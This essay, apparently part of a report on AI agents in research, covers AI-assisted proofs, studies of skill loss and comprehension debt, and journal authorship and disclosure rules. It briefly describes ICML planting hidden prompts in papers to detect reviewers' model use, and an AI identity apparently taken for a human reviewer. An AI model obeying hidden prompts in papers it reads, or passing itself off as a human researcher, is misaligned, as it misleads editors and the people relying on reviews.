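A mathematician doesn't need to know why a theorem is true to use it. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, have the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof confirms a large body of such results. In 1973, for example, Hugh Montgomery showed that if the hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. Claude's summer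 paper had to work without that assumption. Since November, Montgomery's original argument gives the same two thirds directly, so mathematicians can use the result without reading the new proof.

Tao's answer, published three months before the proof, is that mathematicians have always wanted more than solutions. While solving a hard problem, people may develop a technique, form a community around it, train students and write textbooks, and the resulting theory may be useful elsewhere. Solved problems were a good measure of progress because these by-products came with them. An AI that aims only at the solution can produce it without the by-products. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

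The Riemann hypothesis supports his answer better than most problems would. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so the result alone changed few expectations. They hoped a proof would bring new ideas. A surprising answer, though, can be valuable by itself. In July 2026 Claude Fable found a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials has a polynomial inverse. Anyone can check it by calculation. The counterexample ended the search for a general proof, and Yang-Hui He writes that every mathematician he knows is now fixated on the two-dimensional case.

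By-products can also come after an AI proof, as Sawin's better proof, Rubinstein's account and Axiom's extension did within months or days. AI proofs can also contain ideas worth extracting. Researchers who analyzed an earlier OpenAI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, found many familiar ideas in it. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that Alpöge and Claude's proof used something completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

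Somebody has to do this extraction, but mathematics has mostly rewarded whoever solves a problem first. Tao wants to shift credit towards exposition, refereeing and putting results in their final form. Some by-products are hard to recover in any case; seventeen million lines of Lean, for example, contain none of the false starts. Once an AI has solved a problem, students can learn from the solution but can't gain the experience of attacking the problem themselves.

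Campante is more hopeful and concludes that people will value experts more when AI output is hard to judge. His evidence comes from readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. After trying to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, they trusted the news less, including that newspaper, but visited its site more often. The comparison with mathematics is loose, because mathematicians can already use Lean to check which proofs are correct and would need experts mainly to explain them.

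Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result, even with a formal proof, unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. By that standard, Alpöge's proof was not ready for a journal in November. But a strict ban on releasing it would have delayed Sernau's shorter versions and Rubinstein's account, both of which started from the code. Authors can post a certified proof for others to work on and publish it as finished mathematics in a separate step. Alpöge seems to agree, since NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes him as intending to understand the argument, speak about it and "write it properly".

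## Experiments on understanding work that one did not do

Alpöge took part in his project from the start but still has to learn how parts of the proof work. Operators of industrial plants faced a related problem decades ago, when automatic systems took over routine control and left people to step in if something went wrong.

### People who watch a machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation leaves operators with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice they need for it. Operators learn how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback. When they control the plant manually, they also build up a picture of its current state, made up of their earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This takes time, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who only watches makes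 few such decisions and has little to build the picture from.

People also can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, even if they are highly motivated. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Hall was in a similar position when he approved Claude Code's reports module by module.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument with a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program designed to make an expert's decisions. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss was probably caused by the shift from active to passive processing of information. Researchers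 call the difficulty of taking over from an automatic system the out-of-the-loop problem.

The obvious remedy is to leave people some of the control, though *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested different degrees of automation and that their results were somewhat mixed. Staying involved also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

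A pilot may have only seconds to take over, while a researcher can usually spend a week reconstructing what an agent did. In research, the out-of-the-loop problem should therefore lead mainly to extra hours of work, or to missed errors if nobody does that work.

### Learning a library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone had 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

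InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. People without the assistant ran into more errors and solved them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

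The average hides large differences between ways of using the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
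| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent. The people in the first row also let the AI write their code, and took on average only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But there were only two of them. Participants also chose their own way of working, and people who ask good questions may learn more whatever tools they have.

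An earlier pilot with 20 participants found an even larger loss on the quiz, although the assistant did save time in that pilot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials by other groups, whose results differ. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. The tutor raised their practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss on the exam. Barcaui found that students with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

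Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it. Fan also describes Yao's observational study of competitive programmers. Signs of reliance on AI in their practice predicted smaller skill gains for those who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it as a complement.

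So the trials don't support the general claim that AI assistance harms learning, but they fit the narrower idea that people learn from the parts of the thinking they do themselves. But Fan points out that they randomized the tool or access to it, and none randomized how much of the thinking people did.

### Understanding a particular piece of work

A researcher who signs a paper written by an agent needs to understand it, but doesn't necessarily need to learn a new skill. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of understanding by having 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, and the students didn't know that they would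 be asked questions afterwards.

The agent users built a more accurate page in less time. They then answered twelve questions about their own code, most of which was hidden, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the other group. The students also had to add new features, and this time everyone used the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version.

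Careful review seemed to help. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for six who accepted all changes automatically. But the careful reviewers knew more about web programming beforehand. They still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, added a comparison with code that people had never seen. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then inserted faults into both of the participant's programs and into a ready-made version of the third, and the participant had to find them:

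| | Self-written | Written with the assistant | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants took 2.7 times as long to find a fault in code they had not seen before as in their own. Writing the code with the assistant closed about four-fifths of that gap, so writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together evidently gives people much of the understanding they would get from writing the code themselves. Participants who used more of the assistant's code or copied more of the task description into their prompts gained less understanding.

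The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing, but it added half a minute of searching and led people to miss about one more fault in every twelve. Whether the time saved is worth the missed faults depends on how much damage a missed fault does. It would not be worth it in Lijo's example, where a missed fault wastes ten hours.

The test may also exaggerate the advantage of having written the code. Oertel and colleagues changed the programs after the participants had finished, so an author could notice that a line differed from what they remembered. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the faults in their own code by remembering it, and 34 percent of those in the assisted code. An agent's mistakes are there from the beginning, so remembering the original doesn't help find them. Authors might even be worse than strangers at seeing their own mistakes, but this experiment couldn't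 show that.

### Believing that one understands

People can put too little effort into understanding something because they think they already understand it. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI makes this more likely in science. Their main example for an individual researcher is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which someone believes they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. A researcher might build an AI model that predicts something with 97 percent accuracy and conclude that they know what causes it. Messeri and Crockett also describe illusions that affect whole fields, such as assuming that the hypotheses AI can test are the only testable ones.

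They based this hypothesis about scientists on experiments with other people. In one, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves. In others, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants felt they knew how things like zippers worked until they had to explain them in detail. It also cites Chromik and colleagues, who found that people given explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

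Some experiments with language models fit the hypothesis. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises work by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their performance by about four. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a model's suggestions reported a better understanding of the task but failed checks of that understanding about as often as annotators without suggestions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it and didn't recognise this.

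The programmers, however, mostly noticed that they understood less. Shen and Tamkin's participants reported learning less when they had the assistant. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users rated their own understanding lower than the other group did, and that these ratings correlated with measured understanding. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their code higher found faults faster.

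These findings are compatible with an illusion of understanding, because people can know they understand assisted code less well than their own and still overestimate how well they understand it. Of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues asked, 27 rated their understanding of the assisted code at four or five out of five. To measure the illusion directly, an experimenter has to ask people to predict their score on a test, give them the test, and compare the two scores, much as METR did for time savings.

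Knowing about the gap didn't make people more careful. Oertel and colleagues saw no obvious difference in how participants tested assisted and self-written code, and ten people admitted checking the generated code only superficially. Most agent users in Balepur's study still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its changes, despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

### Comprehension debt

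Software engineers call understanding that people put off in this way comprehension debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes it as the growing gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. The term was in use by September 2025, the date of a blog post cited in *The Substrate Collapse* (2026). Unlike Celik and Al-Hashimi's verification debt, comprehension debt can exist even when the code is correct and has passed every test. It becomes a problem when somebody has to change or explain the code.

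Teams sometimes take on this debt deliberately. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students and found that some committed code without knowing why it worked. One student had no trouble until the code needed changes, when even its simplest syntax was hard to follow.

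Diaries and interviews show how the debt arises but not how large it is. Oertel's experiment measured it by the extra time and missed faults, for programs written less than an hour or so before. *VibeJam* (2026) tested people on websites they had built with agents, using questions on which guessing would score 50 percent. They scored 87.5 percent on which features the site had and 62.5 percent on which JavaScript functions it contained. The test had only 27 questions and no comparison group, and some programmers forget the names of functions they wrote themselves.

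How much a person uses AI is a poor guide to their cognitive debt. Someone who delegates a lot can keep the debt low by testing and explaining the results. A single opaque component can create a lot of debt if everything else depends on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects remedies that practitioners suggest, including "comprehension gates", which bar people from merging code they can't explain. In one proposed version, an agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Tao's expert-level talk would be a comprehension gate for mathematics. In their posts, the practitioners recommend such gates but don't measure how much time the gates take or how many errors they prevent.

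A software team can also go without understanding its code and ask an agent to fix it whenever it breaks. Authors are less able to do this because they may have to answer a colleague's question themselves.

### An experiment on joining late

Oertel's comparison comes close to a decision that research teams now face, whether the person who writes up a project should have taken part earlier. But reading a short Java program for two to four minutes is very different from judging a study. An experiment on research could assign experienced researchers at random to one of three roles in a project run by agents:

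- The first researcher chooses the design with the agent and decides what to do after each stage.
- The second reads the same stage reports as they arrive but makes no decisions.
- The third receives only the finished draft, with all the files.

All three participants would work on the same project, and the second and third would receive exactly what the agent produced under the first one's direction. Otherwise the first might do better only because their project was better. Including the second role would separate the benefit of making decisions from the benefit of having more time with the material. Endsley and Kiris drew this distinction between active and passive processing.

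Each researcher would then write the paper alone. The experimenters would place known errors in the project before anyone saw the affected results. One error would leave every number correct, like the outdated definition in Hall's voting study, and another would be an omission. The experimenters would count the errors each author caught, and experts who did not know each author's role would grade the papers. A few weeks later, the authors would predict how well they would answer another expert's questions, and the expert would then question them.

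The experiment would also have to count all the human hours, including those spent in the early stages. If a person spends 20 hours taking part in those stages and saves 10 hours of reconstruction, taking part is worthwhile only if it makes the paper or the answers better. In terms of the speed-up formula, the experiment would measure how much a larger 1 − p lowers r.

Such an experiment would need many researchers. By a standard rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16 / d² people in each, where d is the expected difference between their means, in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, 0.74, would take about 30 researchers per role, and detecting an effect of 0.4 would take 100.

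### From students and programmers to expert researchers

Expertise should reduce the problem, because an experienced researcher already has the concepts that Shen and Tamkin's participants were trying to learn and knows roughly what a plausible result looks like. Messeri and Crockett expect the risk to be low when people use AI for work they could do themselves, such as code they could write given enough time. In Balepur's experiment, students with more background knowledge understood their code better whichever tool they used.

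General experience protects people less when the material is new. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. People with the assistant scored lower than those without it at every level of experience. A researcher whose agent brings in a method from another field is a beginner at that method.

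Experts may also be drawing on knowledge they gained by doing the work by hand. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the first automated plants, where former manual operators monitored the process. Results for today's senior researchers could therefore overstate how well people who train with agents from the start would do.

Differences in motivation also make it hard to apply these experiments to authors. Participants had no reason to study code they didn't expect to see again, while an author knows that reviewers will ask questions. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance and still had to use the aid, the harm almost disappeared. Telling authors at the outset that they will have to defend the work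 might be an easy way to improve their understanding.

Other differences suggest that the problem is larger in research. The tasks in the programming experiments took minutes, and people were tested the same day, whereas a research project can involve weeks of agent work and thousands of decisions. The experiments also used old models. Current agents need less correction, which gives people fewer chances to learn how the work fits together, though Oertel and colleagues note that better models might also write code closer to what people expect. The experiments give good reason to think that people who delegate more will understand less of the result, but their percentages can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for an expert who signs a paper.

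### When explanations from AI help

The same tools can also make unfamiliar work easier to understand. A researcher who has trouble with one step of a derivation can ask about that step, at her own level, without waiting for a colleague. An agent can find the file behind a figure or show a small example. If an explanation replaces an hour of searching, she spends less time understanding the work, even though the work is no simpler. The gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial and the high scores of the people who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant questions are consistent with this.

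Explanations didn't help everyone who asked for them. Six of Balepur's agent users had the agent explain the code, with requests such as "First, explain the whole project". They averaged 64 percent on the questions, about the same as users who copied the task description into their prompts (65 percent). Nine students who translated the requirements into technical terms before asking for code averaged 74 percent. The groups are small and overlap, but getting a general explanation of the code apparently takes less thought than working out what to ask for. More written explanation in the code didn't necessarily help either, since students whose code had a higher share of comments understood it less well.

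An agent might help more by asking questions than by answering them. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Empathy is very different from data analysis, but an author could practise in the same way by explaining the paper to an agent that has the files and points out where the explanation doesn't match them.

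The explanation of why a result holds may also be wrong. The finding by Chromik and colleagues suggests testing the explanation before accepting it. The author can use it to predict what will happen if the agent drops a variable or changes an assumption, and then have the agent run the analysis.

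## Who answers for work that no author did

Journals ask authors to accept responsibility for a paper but seldom ask them to show that they can explain it. This gap mattered less when somebody had to understand most of a study to carry it out.

### The rules and the penalties

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on standards, ruled out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). The human authors must say which tool they used and how, and they are fully responsible for the text, including anything the tool wrote. The American Mathematical Society adopts this statement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

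The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives more detail in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have contributed substantially to the design or the data, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts, and have confidence in that person's work. They report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments and AI help with data or figures in the methods. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section that ICMJE (2026) added in January, requires reviewers and editors to disclose their use of AI too.

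A journal that follows either body could not accept the byline of the summer paper on the Riemann zeta function, which names Claude as its author. But editors do little to find out whether the people on a byline belong there. ICMJE leaves that decision to the authors and refers disputes to their institutions. Schuklenk (2026), an editor of *Bioethics* for 25 years, takes a similar view in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*.

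The best-known penalty comes from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Since May 2026 it has threatened authors with a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. The Decoder gives invented references and leftover comments from the model as examples, and reports that after the ban, authors must get new papers through peer review before submitting them to arXiv. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that this requirement depends on the reason for the suspension, and that three peer-reviewed papers are usually enough to satisfy it. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a team of thousands, it would leave the main sanction to the team.

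The research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that anyone can enforce the ban at scale. A bigger weakness is that it requires evidence that unread papers may not contain. An audit found no invented references in ScientistTwo's papers, so the system's authors could have posted them unread without much risk. A number taken from the wrong run, the most common fault Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, looks like any other number to a moderator. The ban mostly threatens authors who use poor tools or leave obvious traces, and there will be fewer of them as agents improve.

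### Signing after reading half

The rules use "responsible" in more than one sense. In 2011 the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished three senses. Something is attributable to a person if it reflects her character or commitments. She is answerable for it if others can ask for her reasons and she can give them. She is accountable for it if others may blame or penalise her when it goes wrong.

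Suppose an agent writes a forty-page paper, and the researcher who chose the topic reads the first twenty pages carefully, skips the rest and signs it.

| | The half she read | The half she didn't read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributability: is it her own judgement? | Partly, where she weighed a choice and agreed with it | Only the decision to sign without reading |
| Answerability: can she give reasons for the claims? | Often, unless the reasons are in the other half | No |
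| Accountability: can others penalise her for errors? | Yes | Yes |

If she reads half the paper, she can probably answer for less than half of its claims. In the agent's TabPFN paper, for instance, the main text described one method and the appendix another, so a reader who stopped early could have defended the wrong one. If experts had audited a random sample of the agent's claims, she could cite the error rate as a reasonable basis for trusting the pages she hadn't read, but it wouldn't help her explain them.

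Under COPE's rule, she is accountable for all forty pages, though the agent may be better able to answer questions about the last twenty. The *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* accepts that an AI might be able to explain how a text came about, but excludes AI from authorship because only persons can be morally responsible. The researcher therefore takes the blame even if the agent supplies the explanation. As Mo argues, that explanation is worth less than a colleague's because the agent has no reputation to lose.

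### Large collaborations have the same problem

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes COPE to require answerability and argues that many human authors don't meet that standard either. Someone who analyses the data for a medical trial may barely understand its hypothesis. In a multi-site trial, often no one understands both the paper's overall argument and how each part supports it. Some sciences rely on models that have changed over the years in ways nobody can now retrace. So if authors must answer for the whole paper, many important papers have no author.

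Levy considers a weaker reading of ICMJE's fourth condition, under which an author only has to make sure that somebody looks into any problem. He rejects it as too easy to meet, since a research coordinator with no part in the study could do that. In his view, that leaves journals three options. They could drop responsibility as a condition, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly and move many human authors to a lesser category. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

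The Ethics Blog's coverage of the debate that followed describes a position between full and purely local responsibility. Under it, authors answer for the part they are competent to judge, but must also raise any irregularities they suspect elsewhere in the study. This is workable when the other parts have authors who can reply.

Levy may also have misread COPE. Two of COPE's reasons, about conflicts of interest and copyright, concern legal standing, and its statement calls authors "liable" for breaches. If COPE means accountability, a co-author who understands only the statistics can still meet its requirement, because a journal can penalise her. His argument is stronger against ICMJE, which expects authors to understand their role in taking responsibility.

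His examples are little comfort to the researcher who read twenty pages. In a well-run trial, nobody can answer for everything, but each part usually has somebody who can answer for it. Nobody can answer for her last twenty pages. The old scientific models are a closer match, since they also contain parts that nobody can answer for. But other groups have had years to compare such a model's results with observations, which isn't true of a draft that an agent finished last week.

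### Answering for each claim

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, develops Levy's third option into a standard for work done with AI. Contributors need "authorial warrant" for the claims within their contribution, which means they must be able to understand, justify and defend each one. Mirończuk starts from the idea that a person without access to the reasons behind a claim takes responsibility for it in name only. Readers can learn from a disclosure which tool a contributor used, and perhaps for what, but not whether the contributor has access to those reasons.

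How much a researcher has to do depends on how she uses the AI's output. Mirończuk calls delegation routine when it doesn't affect the substance of her judgement, as with formatting, and cognitive when she uses the output to decide which sources, methods or interpretations should count. The same task can be either. Having an agent collect possible references is routine if she assesses each one herself and doesn't assume the list is complete, but cognitive if she relies on the list to decide which earlier work matters.

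Authors may delegate cognitive work to an AI, but they have to check it in a way that suits the task, such as testing code against reference data or considering rival interpretations. They have to reconstruct the reasoning without relying on "the model said so", even if they couldn't have produced the result from scratch.

This standard suits Alpöge's November 2026 announcement of a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprisingly well. He could justify the claim that the theorem is true by pointing to Lean's check, which doesn't depend on trusting Claude, but he could not defend his summary of the parts Claude had worked out. With a standard for individual claims, readers can accept the theorem and treat the summary as unconfirmed, rather than having to accept or reject the whole announcement as they would under a standard for whole papers.

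Warrant doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct. Hall could have defended the definition of voting by mail that Claude Code used, because he had helped to choose it in 2020, but it was out of date. Mirończuk presents warrant only as something responsibility requires. A bigger difficulty is that a paper's conclusion depends on how its claims fit together. In a human team, ICMJE's rule about confidence in co-authors helps, since each author can trust the others to answer for their parts. If an agent did those parts, one person needs warrant for all the claims and for how they combine, which brings back most of the effort that delegation saved.

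*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly advises that a named author answer for each conclusion, and that authors interpret their results before asking an AI to, because seeing the AI's interpretation first influences their own. Nobody else can observe which came first, so colleagues can only test whether the authors can defend the interpretation without AI. There is some evidence for thinking first, though not from a study of researchers. In an experiment by Wong and Qiu that Mirończuk cites, people who came up with their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later creative task without it.

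### When nobody can say whose judgement it was

The approach assumes that people can tell which claims they delegated. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that often they can't. A person may write every sentence of a text whose main angle came from an AI, or may come up with the entire plan for a text that the AI mostly writes. Ye calls this blurring "contribution dissolution", and cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI has little influence on people's overall direction but more on small decisions, which they don't always notice.

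The result can be an "unowned judgment", one that affects other people but that nobody is prepared to take responsibility for. Ye's main example is peer review. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML barred some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their text. It used hidden prompts to detect violations of the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with the suspect reviews. The prompts could reveal that a model had been involved, but not whether a reviewer had considered a criticism, agreed with it and could defend it.

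Disclosure has the same limit. Under John Benjamins' *AI Policy* (2026), for example, authors declare any AI tool they used and explain it in their description of methods. The researcher who read half of her paper could make the same declaration as one who had checked every line. More detailed records, such as a dialog report that lists which decisions came from the person, show where a judgement originated but not whether the person thought it through. She can understand and endorse a judgement that began with the AI, or type one of her own without thinking.

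Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", a few decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. This takes less work than recording everything. But Hall's project had a checkpoint after every module and he mostly answered "Yes, continue", so the checkpoints will only work if somebody asks for the explanation.

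Contribution dissolution also makes credit hard to assign, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof showed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to make solutions break down under a rough external force, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge extended it to smooth forces. OpenAI announced its own proof the day after they posted their results. Buckmaster says the company started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its Codex agent.

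Both statements could be true. News that a method is working can persuade others to try a problem, and that influence wouldn't appear in a log of prompts. Credit matters to researchers because, as the sociologist Robert Merton argued, recognition from peers is the main reward science offers. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that if agents cured cancer, few people outside research would ask who had typed the prompt. They may be right about credit, but people would ask who had approved the cure if it harmed patients.

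### What a signature is worth

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* objects to paying researchers merely to be accountable, because a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". The paper's two researchers include themselves in this criticism, since they read only part of their agents' output. The objection applies equally to the rules on authorship.

The obvious reply is that liability gives people a reason to check, or to acquire the skill to do so. Whether it does can be worked out roughly. For a signer who cares only about her own losses, checking a paper is worth at most

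q × f × d × S hours,

where q is the chance that the paper contains a serious error, f is the share of such errors that her checking would find, d is the chance that somebody later exposes an error she missed, and S is what exposure would cost her, in hours of work.

With invented values of q = 0.3, f = 0.7, d = 0.05 and S = 1,000, checking is worth 10.5 hours of her time, less than half of the three-day review that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for each of their papers. If the subject is beyond her and she would find only one error in twenty, checking is worth 45 minutes. Raising the penalty tenfold would bring that to 7.5 hours, but she would still miss 95 percent of the errors.

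Liability can push people to check work when they are able to but would rather not, but it doesn't help when they can't check. It can also change which papers people sign. An author who knows she can't judge a paper may find a co-author who can, choose a subject she understands, or leave the draft unpublished. That is probably liability's most useful effect on agents' work, because running agents in an unfamiliar field is otherwise so easy.

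It works less well where exposure is rare or selective. If moderators look for invented references, authors have a reason to check references and little reason to check anything else. Authors also don't always have a free choice about signing. Ye mentions the "moral crumple zone", meaning that blame for an automated system can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. A professor who signs an unread paper has only herself to blame, but a doctoral student whose supervisor runs the agents may not feel able to refuse.

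A signature has some value even if nobody checked the work. ICMJE expects the corresponding author to respond to criticism after publication and to supply data when a journal asks. So somebody has to correct or retract the paper, although readers may have relied on it for years by then.

### Few people disclose, and those who do lose trust

An author who discloses that an agent did the work invites closer scrutiny, which raises d in the formula. This gives her a reason not to disclose it, and most people seem not to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment in which only about a fifth of the participants who had written with a model mentioned it, and more than half opposed mandatory disclosure.

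Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. Mirończuk reports a study by He and Bu in which roughly 70 percent of journals had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1 percent of the full texts published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate rose from about 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. If a fifth of authors who used AI disclosed it, the 2025 rate would mean that only about 2 percent of papers involved AI. Statistical signs in the texts suggest much wider use, so authors probably disclose less often than the people in the experiment did. Not every author who left out a disclosure broke a rule, because some journals exempt routine language editing.

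The reluctance is understandable, because in thirteen experiments, also cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, people who admitted using AI earned less trust than those who kept quiet about it. Mirończuk describes a study in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a scientist who had delegated part of a research project. When the work went to a language model instead of a doctoral student, participants found the delegation less acceptable, trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate results. The participants were not experts, and nobody told them how the scientist had checked the output.

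That missing information could explain much of the penalty. A reader who knows only that an agent did the analysis has learned of a new source of error but not what anyone did to control it, so lower trust is reasonable. Stating what was checked, by whom and how might repair some of that trust, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

Gusev and Bernal Neira want the penalty to disappear. They would judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how it was checked, so that authors gain nothing by hiding their methods. But readers can't easily check whether a result is correct, so they rely on signs such as who did the work. The two researchers argue more convincingly against trying to detect AI use. Rewording removes statistical watermarks from text, detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than other writers, and a theorem carries no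 trace of what produced it.

### Registering the agent and examining the author

Some proposals would give institutions better evidence than a signed declaration. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) suggest a public register of AI systems that write papers, modelled on ORCID, which gives human researchers permanent ID numbers. Each entry would name the model and its version and link to the ORCID of at least one person who operates it, and a prototype exists. One AI identity has already published more than a dozen papers and been invited to review by a journal editor who apparently thought it was a human researcher.

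If a paper with such an identifier turned out to contain fabricated data, a journal would know whom to contact. The identifier helps with accountability but not answerability, because a person can register an agent without reading anything it writes. Registration would also depend on honesty. Vidal and Monperrus tell publishers that they could use the identifier to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically, which gives operators a strong reason to put a human name on the paper instead.

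An exam tests more directly whether someone can answer for a paper. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write questions about a paper and grade the answers. Some questions asked the examinee to pick the correct version of a detail. Others asked for the unstated reason behind a choice, an explanation of a concept the paper takes for granted, or conditions in which the finding would fail. Thirty-one researchers, mostly doctoral students, each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about a paper of their own and another 15 to answer eight about a paper they had received the day before.

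A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90 percent of the time (AUC = 0.90). Whether the unfamiliar paper came from the participant's own field made no statistically detectable difference. This suggests that general expertise isn't enough to pass, though 31 people is a small sample for showing that.

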